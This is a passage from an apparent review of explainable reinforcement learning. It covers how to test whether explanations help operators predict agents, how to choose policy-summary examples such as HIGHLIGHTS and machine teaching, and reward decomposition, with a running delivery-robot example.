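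Including questions that nobody can answer reliably also makes the gain smaller. If an agent in the same state picks one route 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, even someone who understands the agent perfectly can predict its choice with only 70% accuracy.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Baer and colleagues found that participants whose overlays were always in the right place averaged 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Some of them predicted very well, while others did little better than guessing. An organisation choosing people to supervise an agent needs to know which of them can predict it well.

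### Penalising confident errors

Operators who are unsure what the agent will do can watch it more closely, but those who are confidently wrong probably won't. A good test therefore has operators state how likely each of their predictions is to be right, and penalizes confident errors the most.

The Brier score, originally devised for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability an operator gives a prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An operator who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Suppose two operators each predict a robot's choice between two routes correctly 65% of the time. The one who always claims to be 90% sure averages 0.29, and the one who always says 65% averages 0.23. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the overconfident operator does worse than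 someone who claims no idea which route the robot will take.

Towers and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence. When participants saw a description of the agent's next action and were "very confident" about its goal, they were right only 21% of the time, slightly below chance. When the explanation instead showed videos of the agent in similar situations during training, "very confident" answers were right 60% of the time, and accuracy mostly rose with confidence.

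### When the explanation gives away the answer

If the robot announces that it is taking the long route because of the crowd, anyone can name that route without understanding the robot's priorities. LIME has a similar problem, because its explanations include the classifier's predicted output. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for the examples they learned from but not for the test cases.

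They also ran a counterfactual test. Participants saw an input, the classifier's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicted the output for an altered version of the input. The explanation can include the original output without revealing the new one. For example, an operator might learn that the robot took the long route to avoid three people, and then have to predict what it would do if two of them left.

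During the test, Baer and colleagues instead showed participants an overlay that marked only where to look on the curve. Peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere, so the overlay was useless to someone who did not know what to look for.

Some giveaways are harder to spot. One explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man study showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life ever expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Participants recognised that agent about half the time, but identified the other three about 30% of the time on average. The overall score of 34.9% therefore makes the explanation look more useful than it was for most goals.

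### Why ratings are a weak substitute

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system. People often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking whether an explanation satisfied them is less reliable than testing their predictions, though it takes much less work.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the classifier gave its answer. They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A combination of four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants gave the videos and the next-action descriptions similar average ratings for understanding (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), although they identified the goal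 53% of the time with the videos and 29% with the descriptions. According to Towers and colleagues, earlier experiments by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues also found that ratings were a poor guide to performance.

Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This makes ratings hard to rely on, because operators usually can't check whether an explanation is correct.

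Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. They would still collect ratings, which help show whether people will want to use an explanation and whether their confidence is justified. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *BXRL*. They suggest user studies with objective measures of success to compare explanations as different as text and plots.

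### Two studies from 2026

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested diagrams that show how the numbers of different units in a strategy game affect one another. An arrow might show that building more of one unit tends to reduce the enemy's supply of another. Eight experienced players of such games saw a position and predicted what would happen over the next few steps. Each player answered different questions with and without the diagrams. All eight answers were correct with the diagrams, compared with four of eight without them.

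The study's strengths are that it asked about the agent's future behaviour, offered six or eight options in its published examples, and compared each player's performance under both conditions. But it had only eight players. Assuming one answer per player in each condition, four did better with the diagrams and none did worse. If the diagrams made no difference, all four would still do better in the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

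The conditions also differed in ways other than the diagrams. Players without the diagrams could look back at earlier positions and see scores for how much each feature mattered, while players with them could not look back. The diagrams also nearly gave away some answers. One question was which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and players had a diagram of such effects for that very position. This may be a fair test of a tool that operators will always have in front of them, but it can't show that players learned anything about the agent that they could apply elsewhere.

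In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man and built a decision tree to imitate it. The tree was a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about whether unnamed numerical features were above or below certain thresholds. They tested whether 50 participants could work out the tree's choices, rather than the agent's. They gave participants the tree and a few game positions, and marked an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output.

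This measures whether people can follow a flowchart. A participant could get every answer right without knowing anything about the game. They would still fail to predict the original agent wherever the tree differs from it. In a lunar-landing game from the same paper, one tree matched its agent in 78% of states, so someone who followed it perfectly would mispredict the agent in the other 22%.

The study had only four questions and no comparison group. Participants rated their trust in the tree, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the tree made the agent seem more trustworthy, or whether any added trust was justified. It would have been more useful to have half the participants study the tree and the other half watch the agent play, then have everyone predict the original agent's choices in new positions.

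## Choosing which past behaviour to show

An agent's log may run to thousands of hours, but its operator has time to watch only a few minutes. Someone therefore has to choose the examples for a policy summary, a small set of examples that show the operator what the agent did in particular situations. The first few minutes of the log may show nothing informative, and researchers have developed two better ways to choose. One is to pick the moments when the agent's choice of action mattered most. The other is to pick examples from which a learner could infer the agent's priorities.

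Some agents hardly need a summary of their past behaviour. If one number describes a delivery robot's priorities, it is simplest to tell the operator that the robot will take up to 3.5 minutes longer to avoid passing one person. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) expect that stating the weights in a reward function works best when there are few of them and each is easy to interpret. They expect demonstrations to work better when there are many weights or the weights are hard to interpret, partly because people may be unable to predict the agent's behaviour from the numbers. They proposed an experiment to test this but reported no results.

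### Moments when a lot depends on the choice

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, call a state important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. They measure this by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions *a* available in state *s*.

Suppose the delivery robot loses one point per minute and 3.5 points per person it passes (its true value of *w*), and the short route always takes 10 minutes. With three people on the short route and a three-minute detour, the Q-values are −10 − 10.5 = −20.5 for the short route and −13 for the long one, so the importance is 7.5. With one person and a five-minute detour, the Q-values are −13.5 and −15, so the importance is only 1.5.

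The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state it reaches. The summary holds a fixed number of clips. Once it is full, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary if the new state is more important. Each clip also includes the steps just before and after the important state, because a single action means little without its context.

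Important states often resemble each other, so this method can fill a summary with near-copies. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and holds an empty corridor with a 12-minute detour (importance 12) and the delivery past three people (importance 7.5). The robot then reaches an empty corridor with an 11-minute detour (importance 11). HIGHLIGHTS drops the delivery and keeps the two empty corridors. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, which is the corridor with the 12-minute detour. That corridor is more important, so the summary doesn't change.

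The formula can also overstate a decision's importance when one option is always terrible, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. Suppose the robot could also drive down a staircase, with a Q-value of −60. With one person and a three-minute detour, the other Q-values are −13.5 for the short route and −13 for the long one. The gap between best and worst is 47, so the decision looks very important, although the robot would never seriously consider the stairs. Another version of the formula subtracts the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, and gives an importance of 0.5.

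### Do highlights help people?

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents trained to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Agents that had trained longer scored better. Participants saw five clips of each of two agents and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early on.

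A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made the odds of a correct choice about five times as high, and HIGHLIGHTS made them about three times as high. The greater variety in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped most with the hardest choice, which was between the two weaker agents. For that choice, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained this choice by saying they had seen the weakest agent get caught by a ghost.

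These are large effects, but picking the better player is different from predicting its next move. People can see from a clip of an agent getting caught that it plays badly, but not which way it will turn at the next junction. Confidence was again a poor indicator of accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS improved people's choices between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents but made them no more confident than random clips did.

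HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's estimates. If an agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there may be close together, and the algorithm will then leave that situation out of the summary. Separate summaries also don't always reveal how two agents differ. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that a strong and a weak agent may act alike in the states that matter most to both, so their summaries can look the same. Someone comparing two agents would learn more from states where they act differently.

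A large gap doesn't mean that the agent is doing well, either. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) collected runs of a simulated lunar lander from throughout its training and ranked them by their average gap. The top five all lasted until the 1,000-step limit, with an average reward of 117. Multiplying each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal produced a different top five, which averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The second ranking is a good way to find an agent's best runs, but an operator also needs to see how the agent fails. The study did not test whether the selected runs helped people.

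Saulières describes later versions of HIGHLIGHTS that add saliency maps or divide the agent's expected reward into parts. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a study of written summaries.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea to help people decide when to take over from an agent. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well, which they define as

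max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > *t*

for some threshold *t*. If the Q-values are not available, a researcher can look for states in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This works only if training encouraged the agent to vary its actions when the choice made little difference. Otherwise the agent may act predictably everywhere, and every state will look critical.

To avoid showing nearly identical states, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of simulated driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group. They then asked 60 people how likely they would be to take control from each of two driving policies in a series of situations. The policies crashed about equally often, but one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. People who had seen the critical states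 were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy, while those who had seen a one-minute video or random states were not.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that people have trouble noticing what a summary leaves out. In it, 72 people rated an agent that plays Pong after seeing made-up sets of its critical states. They trusted the agent much less when one of the states showed the paddle making the wrong move. Their ratings did not fall significantly when a state that should have been critical was missing, which implied that the agent didn't recognise the danger. A summary should therefore show an agent's mistakes directly, because operators may not infer them from a missing state.

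### Important moments can teach very little

States where the agent's choice matters a lot are often poor examples for learning its priorities. The table shows five deliveries by a robot whose *w* is 3.5.

| Delivery | Robot's route | Importance | What the route shows about *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people, 12-minute detour | Short | 12 | Nothing |
| Three people, 3-minute detour | Long | 7.5 | Above 1 |
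| One person, 5-minute detour | Short | 1.5 | At most 5 |
| One person, 4-minute detour | Short | 0.5 | At most 4 |
| One person, 3-minute detour | Long | 0.5 | Above 3 |

Suppose the operator has seen only the second and third of these, the crowded and quiet deliveries from earlier. They still can't predict the route with two people and a four-minute detour, because it depends on whether *w* is above 2. Watching the robot make a three-minute detour around one person would show them that it is. Watching it in the empty corridor wouldn't help, although that delivery has the highest importance in the table.

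When the robot has people to avoid, a wide gap between its two routes usually means it would have made the same choice with many other values of *w*. A narrow gap shows where its preference changes. Operators still need to see high-stakes moments, since those need the most careful watching, but they won't necessarily help operators predict how the agent makes trade-offs.

### Choosing examples that would teach a learner

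Machine teaching starts from a model of how a learner draws conclusions, and picks the examples that would bring that learner closest to the truth. Huang and colleagues used it in their 2017 study of self-driving cars. Their modelled learner uses Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, but to infer the car's reward weights, θ (for the delivery robot, simply *w*), from its behaviour ξ in *n* situations:

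P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

The teacher knows the true weights and looks for situations that lead the learner to give those weights the highest possible probability. Huang and colleagues' program added one situation at a time, always choosing the one that raised this probability most, and stopped at ten or when no other situation would raise it.

The choice of examples depends on P(ξ | θ), which is how likely the learner thinks behaviour ξ would be if the agent had weights θ. An exact learner sets this to 1 if the behaviour is the best possible under those weights and to 0 otherwise. After seeing the agent take one three-minute detour around one person, an exact learner would rule out every value of *w* up to 3. That includes 2.99, for which the two routes differ by only a hundredth of a point, a difference too small for any real operator to notice.

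An approximate learner compares what the agent did with what it would have done under other weights, and measures the distance *d* between the two. It either keeps every set of weights for which *d* is within some tolerance, or makes each set less likely in proportion to e^(−λ*d*), where λ controls how quickly the probability falls. Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

- the reward that the observed path gives up, under the weights in question, compared with the best path
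- the average physical distance between the two paths
- whether the two paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car, with a distance of zero if they do and infinity if they don't.

The best example to show can change if the learner is imprecise. A two-minute detour around one person would show an exact learner that *w* is above 2, which is just enough to predict the route with two people and a four-minute detour. But suppose the operator can't tell which route is better when the difference is half a point or less. After seeing the two-minute detour, the operator would think *w* could be as low as 1.5, and so couldn't predict the route. Even for this operator, the three-minute detour rules out everything below 2.5, so it works for both learners.

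In the main study, participants watched examples of a simulated car sharing a three-lane highway with one other car. In each of six new situations, they then picked the path that best matched the car's driving style from four options. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. The researchers recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check.

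The exact model yielded just one example, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. The best approximate model, which used physical distance and a fixed tolerance, led to significantly better scores (p = 0.025). However, the researchers picked it from five approximate models after seeing the scores, and most of the five did little better than the exact model.

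Chosen examples also have to teach people more than the examples they would come across anyway. In a follow-up, the researchers showed eight random examples to 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check. People scored higher when the examples were chosen using the best approximate model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Showing more examples didn't seem to help, since the correlation between the number of examples and people's scores was only 0.03.

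### Showing both sides of a choice

People's mistakes suggested a reason for these weak results. Participants who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging ahead of another car, tended to expect that strategy every time. When the car did the opposite in a test, they did worse than people who had seen no examples of that kind of situation. Huang and colleagues counted the examples each person had seen of the strategy used in each test, and gave a negative count to people who had seen only the opposite strategy. This count correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), though the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern.

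They then changed the program to add examples of any strategy it had not yet shown, once the modelled learner would learn little from further examples. They recruited another 63 people and kept 53. Examples chosen using the best approximate model and this added coverage beat the original random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly beat the original random examples (p = 0.159).

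This is modest evidence. The p-value of 0.049 is barely below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment. Still, the mistake is what one would expect from people who predict by recalling similar cases, and guarding against it takes little effort.

For the delivery robot, a summary with good coverage would show it making a three-minute detour around one person and declining a four-minute detour around another. An operator who matches new cases to past ones can see from this pair where the robot's choice changes, and an operator who reasons from its aims can infer that *w* is between 3 and 4. Supporting both methods matters because Lage and colleagues found that people use different methods for different tasks.

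### Starting from what the learner already believes

People learn the most from an example when they expected something else. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses this idea to choose demonstrations. In one of its tasks, a delivery robot moved around a grid and was penalised as much for crossing mud as for taking three steps. The first demonstration might show the robot taking two extra steps to avoid mud, from which people can infer that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two steps. They may then expect the robot to take even longer detours. A good second demonstration shows it driving through mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps, because people can then infer that crossing mud is also no worse than taking four steps.

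To find such demonstrations, the program sampled sets of weights that the learner might still believe in and worked out what the learner would expect the robot to do under each. It then picked the demonstration with the highest ratio between the range of possible weights before it and the range after. If an operator thinks that *w* is between 1 and 5, seeing the robot take a three-minute detour around one person reduces the range from 4 to 2, a ratio of 2. Seeing it take a two-minute detour, or refuse a four-minute one, reduces the range only to 3. But once the operator knows that *w* is above 3, seeing the robot refuse the four-minute detour halves the range again, so it is a good second example.

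The same reasoning can identify hard test questions. A learner will probably get a question wrong if few of the beliefs they might still hold lead to the right answer. The 212 people whose answers the researchers analysed averaged 86% accuracy on the questions that were easiest by this measure and 40% on the hardest.

The demonstrations raised accuracy on the hard questions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on the easy ones from 90% to 83%, compared with an earlier method that ignored what the learner believed. The overall difference was not significant, and participants reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. Introducing the robot's priorities gradually, rather than all at once, made no significant difference either.

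A teacher who checks what people have learned can correct such problems along the way. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) wrote a program that tracked many possible versions of what a participant believed and updated the likelihood of each after every demonstration. At the end of each lesson, the participant predicted the robot's path in a new situation. If the prediction was wrong, the program used the error to revise its estimate of the participant's beliefs, showed the correct path, gave another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding and tested the participant again.

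The researchers compared this method with a fixed series of demonstrations, and with demonstrations followed by tests and corrections but no extra teaching. They analysed the results of 204 people in two tasks by measuring regret, the reward that the robot would lose by following the participant's predicted path instead of its own. Small errors therefore count for less than serious ones. Average regret was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with the fixed series, a reduction of 43% (p = 0.027). It was 0.29 with demonstrations, tests and corrections but no extra teaching, which did not differ significantly from either.

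Most of the benefit came in the harder task. The three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, so the full method did not simply give people more material. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the groups.

This study gives the strongest evidence among these teaching studies that well-chosen examples improve prediction. But the tasks used small grids, and the researchers told participants which features affected the robot's reward. An operator at work may have to discover those features, and people often attend to the wrong ones.

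In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested two more classroom techniques on similar tasks. Some participants explained their predictions, while others explained and corrected a mistake that earlier participants had often made. Neither technique significantly affected predictions, but the study had only 39 participants and could easily have missed an effect. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and trade-offs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. In Lage and colleagues' medical task, by contrast, most people matched new cases to earlier ones.

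### Summaries for teams of agents

An operator who supervises several agents may need to predict which agents will do which jobs, and in what order. Summarising each agent separately can hide how the agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a summary for teams in which each agent makes its own decisions and sees only its immediate surroundings.

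Their program combines the agents' lists of completed tasks from one run into a single diagram. Each task appears once, labelled with the agents that did it, and arrows show which tasks had to come before others. Suppose one warehouse robot clears an aisle, another fetches a trolley, and the two then move a heavy crate together. The diagram has an arrow from each of the first two tasks to moving the crate, but none between the first two, because neither robot did both and their lists don't show which came first.

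The researchers tested a display based on these diagrams with 20 people. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the display, and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each agent. They had to say, for example, which robots were most likely to complete a task, or whether one task always came before another. The display contained the answers, so the study tested whether people could read a summary, not whether they could predict the team's behaviour in a new situation.

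The display showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, which is sensible if a team has a few usual ways of working. But in the researchers' largest search-and-rescue example, with nine agents and seven tasks, every run produced a different diagram. No plan is typical of such a team, so examples that show what makes the agents switch between kinds of plan would help its operator more.

### A procedure for choosing examples

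No algorithm has enough evidence behind it to be the obvious choice, so a team preparing a summary could combine the more promising ideas as follows.

1. List the kinds of choice that the operator will have to predict. Set some cases aside for testing, so that the summary does not contain the answers.
2. Write down several sets of priorities that the agent might plausibly have, and work out what it would do under each in a range of situations. Discard the situations in which every set leads to the same action.
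3. Run the agent in the remaining situations, because its behaviour may differ from its design. Pick the example that rules out the most incorrect priorities, then the one that rules out the most of those that remain. Prefer examples that rule them out by a clear margin.
4. Check that the summary shows every strategy the agent uses in each kind of situation. If a small change in circumstances makes it switch, show the cases on either side of the switch next to each other.
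5. Add moments when a mistake would be costly, with one example from each group of similar cases. Include real failures, and use incident reports as well as Q-values to find them.
6. Point out the moment that matters in each clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was highlighting. Also say how common each situation is, since Amir and Amir warn that people may otherwise give particular events too much or too little weight.
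7. Ask a few operators to predict the cases set aside in step 1. When they make a mistake, show them what the agent did, add an example that addresses the misunderstanding, and test them again on a new case.

The delivery robot's summary might begin by showing it make the three-minute detour around one person and refuse a four-minute one. A second pair of clips could show it make a six-minute detour around two people and refuse an eight-minute one, so that operators see how its choice depends on the number of people. The last clip might show a failure: the robot refused a four-minute detour and drove past three people because a glass door hid two of them from its sensors. It detected only one person, so its Q-values for the two routes differed by half a point, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably have left this delivery out.

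## Showing what the agent expects to gain from each option

An operator watching a clip of an agent sees what it did but has to infer why. Reward decomposition shows some of the reasons directly by splitting each action's Q-value into one part for each kind of reward. The operator sees these parts in a bar chart, with a set of bars for each action.

### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Earlier researchers had split up rewards to help agents learn faster. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the same idea to explain decisions. The designer divides the reward function into kinds, such as travel time and passing people. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind, adds them together and picks the action with the highest total:

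Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Suppose there are two people on the delivery robot's short route, and the long route takes four minutes longer. As before, the short route takes 10 minutes, and the robot loses one point per minute and 3.5 points per person.

| Kind of reward | Short route | Long route | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −10 | −14 | −4 |
| Passing people | −7 | 0 | +7 |
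| Total | −17 | −14 | +3 |

The robot takes the long route, losing four points for delay to avoid losing seven for crowding. Seven points for two people is 3.5 per person, and four points for four minutes is one per minute, so *w* is 3.5. Without the bars, this delivery would show only that *w* is above 2.

With bars, it also matters less which delivery the operator sees. The operator could work out *w* just as well from the delivery past three people with a three-minute detour, although the robot's route alone shows only that *w* is above 1. An empty corridor would still reveal nothing about *w*, because both bars for passing people would be zero.

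Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column of the table a reward difference explanation. It has one bar for each kind of reward, showing how much better or worse the chosen action is than an alternative. With many kinds of reward, even this can be a lot to read, so they also devised a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. It then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was needed.

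Suppose the robot's designers also penalise noise, battery use and entering private areas. Compared with the short route, the long one is better by 7 points for people, 2 for privacy and 1 for noise, and worse by 4 for time and 1 for battery use. The disadvantages total 5, so the 7 points for people alone outweigh them. The delay, the largest disadvantage, is enough to show why the robot needed that advantage. The operator therefore sees two bars instead of five. These two bars explain this decision well, but an operator who never sees the privacy bar will struggle to predict what the robot does when a shortcut runs through a private office.

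### A tall bar can mean a frequent outcome

The height of a bar depends on how much the agent values an outcome and how much of that outcome it expects. Suppose the robot's Q-values cover the rest of its shift, and after this delivery it expects to travel for 100 more minutes and pass six more people, whichever route it takes now. The bars for the long route become −114 for time and −21 for people, and the bars for the short route become −110 and −28. An operator who takes the tallest bar to be the top priority will conclude that the robot cares mostly about time, although it would travel 3.5 minutes longer to avoid passing one person.

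Difference bars solve this problem because the rest of the shift is the same after either route, so it cancels out and leaves −4 for time and +7 for people. But difference bars don't help with unlikely outcomes. If a collision costs 200 points and one route has a 1% chance of causing one, the collision bar for that route is −2, the same as for two minutes of delay. The bar is short because a collision is unlikely, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the robot gives little weight to avoiding collisions.

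Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) encountered the same problem in Pac-Man in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and 20 to 160 for a ghost, which Pac-Man can eat only for a short time after eating a power pill. An agent that used these values unchanged still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them.

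One remedy is to show the expected quantities as well as the points. Instead of a single bar of −21, the operator would see that the robot expects to pass six people and lose 3.5 points for each. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that can forecast events as well as rewards. The method also splits each kind of reward over time, so people can see when the agent expects to collect it.

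People may still find such forecasts hard to interpret, as they did when Towers and colleagues tested a display of expected rewards in Ms. Pac-Man. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate, another earned a point for each energy pill or ghost, and a third earned half a point for every step it survived. To tell the agents apart, participants had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency they saw. The task would have been much easier if the display had labeled the rewards by kind.

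### What bars require of the agent's design

Designers have to divide the reward function into types of reward that mean something to the operator, and the agent has to learn a separate estimate for each. Designers usually give the agent's neural network several outputs or train several networks. Using separate estimates doesn't necessarily make the agent perform worse. In a driving simulator, Septon and colleagues' agent averaged a reward of 39 with separate estimates and 38 with a single one.

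The method also works for agents that don't choose by comparing Q-values. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues built it into a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. If the reward function is a single block of code, a language model can help divide it. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), the language model identifies the components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. A developer should check that the new labels match what the code rewards, because operators will rely on them.

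The bars also depend on how the agent learns. After each step in training, the algorithm moves the estimate for each kind of reward *c* towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three algorithms, which differ in the next action they assume:

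- HRA (hybrid reward architecture) assumes, for each kind of reward, the action that is best for that kind alone.
- SARSA assumes the action that the agent takes next in training, which is sometimes a random experiment.
- drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) assumes the action with the highest total.

With HRA, the bars can show an impossible future. Suppose the robot's next junction again has two people on the short route and a four-minute detour. HRA's estimate for time is based on taking the short route, with no delay, while its estimate for people is based on taking the long route, with nobody to pass. Together the estimates predict no loss, although the robot will lose four points for delay.

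In Juozapaitis and colleagues' experiment on a small grid, this error made an HRA agent directly below a treasure chest walk into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the agent estimated its gain from gold as if it could still collect some gold first, and its gain from treasure as if it would get the treasure as well. The bars showed the mistake behind the agent's choice but poorly predicted what it would collect.

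With SARSA, the bars include the effects of random choices that the agent makes only during training. Suppose the robot picks a route at random one time in ten during training, and so takes the crowded route about one time in 20. If it expects 20 more corridors with two people in each, and later rewards count in full, its bar for people will include −7 for encounters that the trained robot would avoid.

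drQ doesn't have either problem. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that its estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy, provided that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action and tries them all often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though on the small grid a network trained in this way came very close to the correct values.

Bars can also reveal priorities that the designers did not expect. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. The agent was penalised for crashing and rewarded for landing safely, but it also received shaping rewards, extra rewards meant to guide learning, for things such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. The bars showed that the rewards for speed and distance drove the agent's decisions at most points, even just above the pad, where one would expect the crash penalty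 to matter most. An operator who assumed that the agent was mainly trying to avoid a crash could predict its choices correctly until that aim conflicted with the rewards for speed and distance.

### Recognising an agent's priorities

Saulières lists several studies that combine reward decomposition with other explanations. Septon and colleagues combined it with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when the agent's choice of action greatly affects its expected reward. They asked whether bars help people recognise an agent's priorities, and whether the choice of moments still matters once people have bars.

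Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Two groups watched short videos, centred either on moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or on random ones. The other two saw still images of the same kinds of moments, with bars underneath. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, and said which the agent prioritised or whether it gave both equal weight. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

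The first experiment had 127 participants and used a simulated highway. Its four agents received different rewards for three kinds of driving, and all lost three points for a crash.

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second experiment had 159 participants and three Pac-Man agents. One used the game's rewards unchanged and so mostly pursued normal pills. Another gave power pills 100 times the weight of everything else. The third multiplied the reward for ghosts by 10 and the rewards for both kinds of pill by 0.1.

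Participants who saw the bars judged the agents' priorities significantly better in both experiments (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man), although they saw still images while the others saw videos. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only for people without bars in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars were so well suited to the task that it mattered less which moments people saw.

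The Pac-Man result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers couldn't determine the correct answers from the reward values alone, because the agents' preferences also depended on how many pills and ghosts they could reach, so they decided what each agent preferred by examining its actions and Q-values over several full games. The bars displayed those Q-values, so the test partly measured whether people could read the chart. The highway experiment is a better test because the correct order followed from the rewards in the table above.

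The hardest comparisons were between priorities of similar strength. The Fast and Furious agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows the share of correct answers for this agent.

| What participants saw | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos without bars | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Images with bars | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Without bars, people did worse than they would have by guessing, so the videos may have misled some of them. With bars, people got about half of the answers right. HIGHLIGHTS seems to have helped a little more, but this could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely (0.34 to 0.54 and 0.41 to 0.69).

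Bars helped much less with a close comparison in Pac-Man. Fewer than a third of people in each condition recognised that the ghost-hunting agent prioritised ghosts over normal pills. The share was 0.31 with bars and HIGHLIGHTS videos, 0.30 with HIGHLIGHTS videos alone, 0.20 with bars and random videos, and 0.12 with random videos alone. The game gives at least 20 times as many points for a ghost as for a pill, and this agent's weights favoured ghosts by another factor of 100. Yet its Q-values for the two were close, probably because pills are everywhere and chances to eat ghosts are rare. The Pac-Man bars also covered only the action that the agent chose, so people couldn't compare options and cancel out what they had in common.

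Participants' ratings barely reflected how well they judged the agents' priorities. On the highway, satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 with random videos and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups. People who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos were therefore about as satisfied as people who saw bars, although they judged the agents' priorities less well.

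### Predicting the next action

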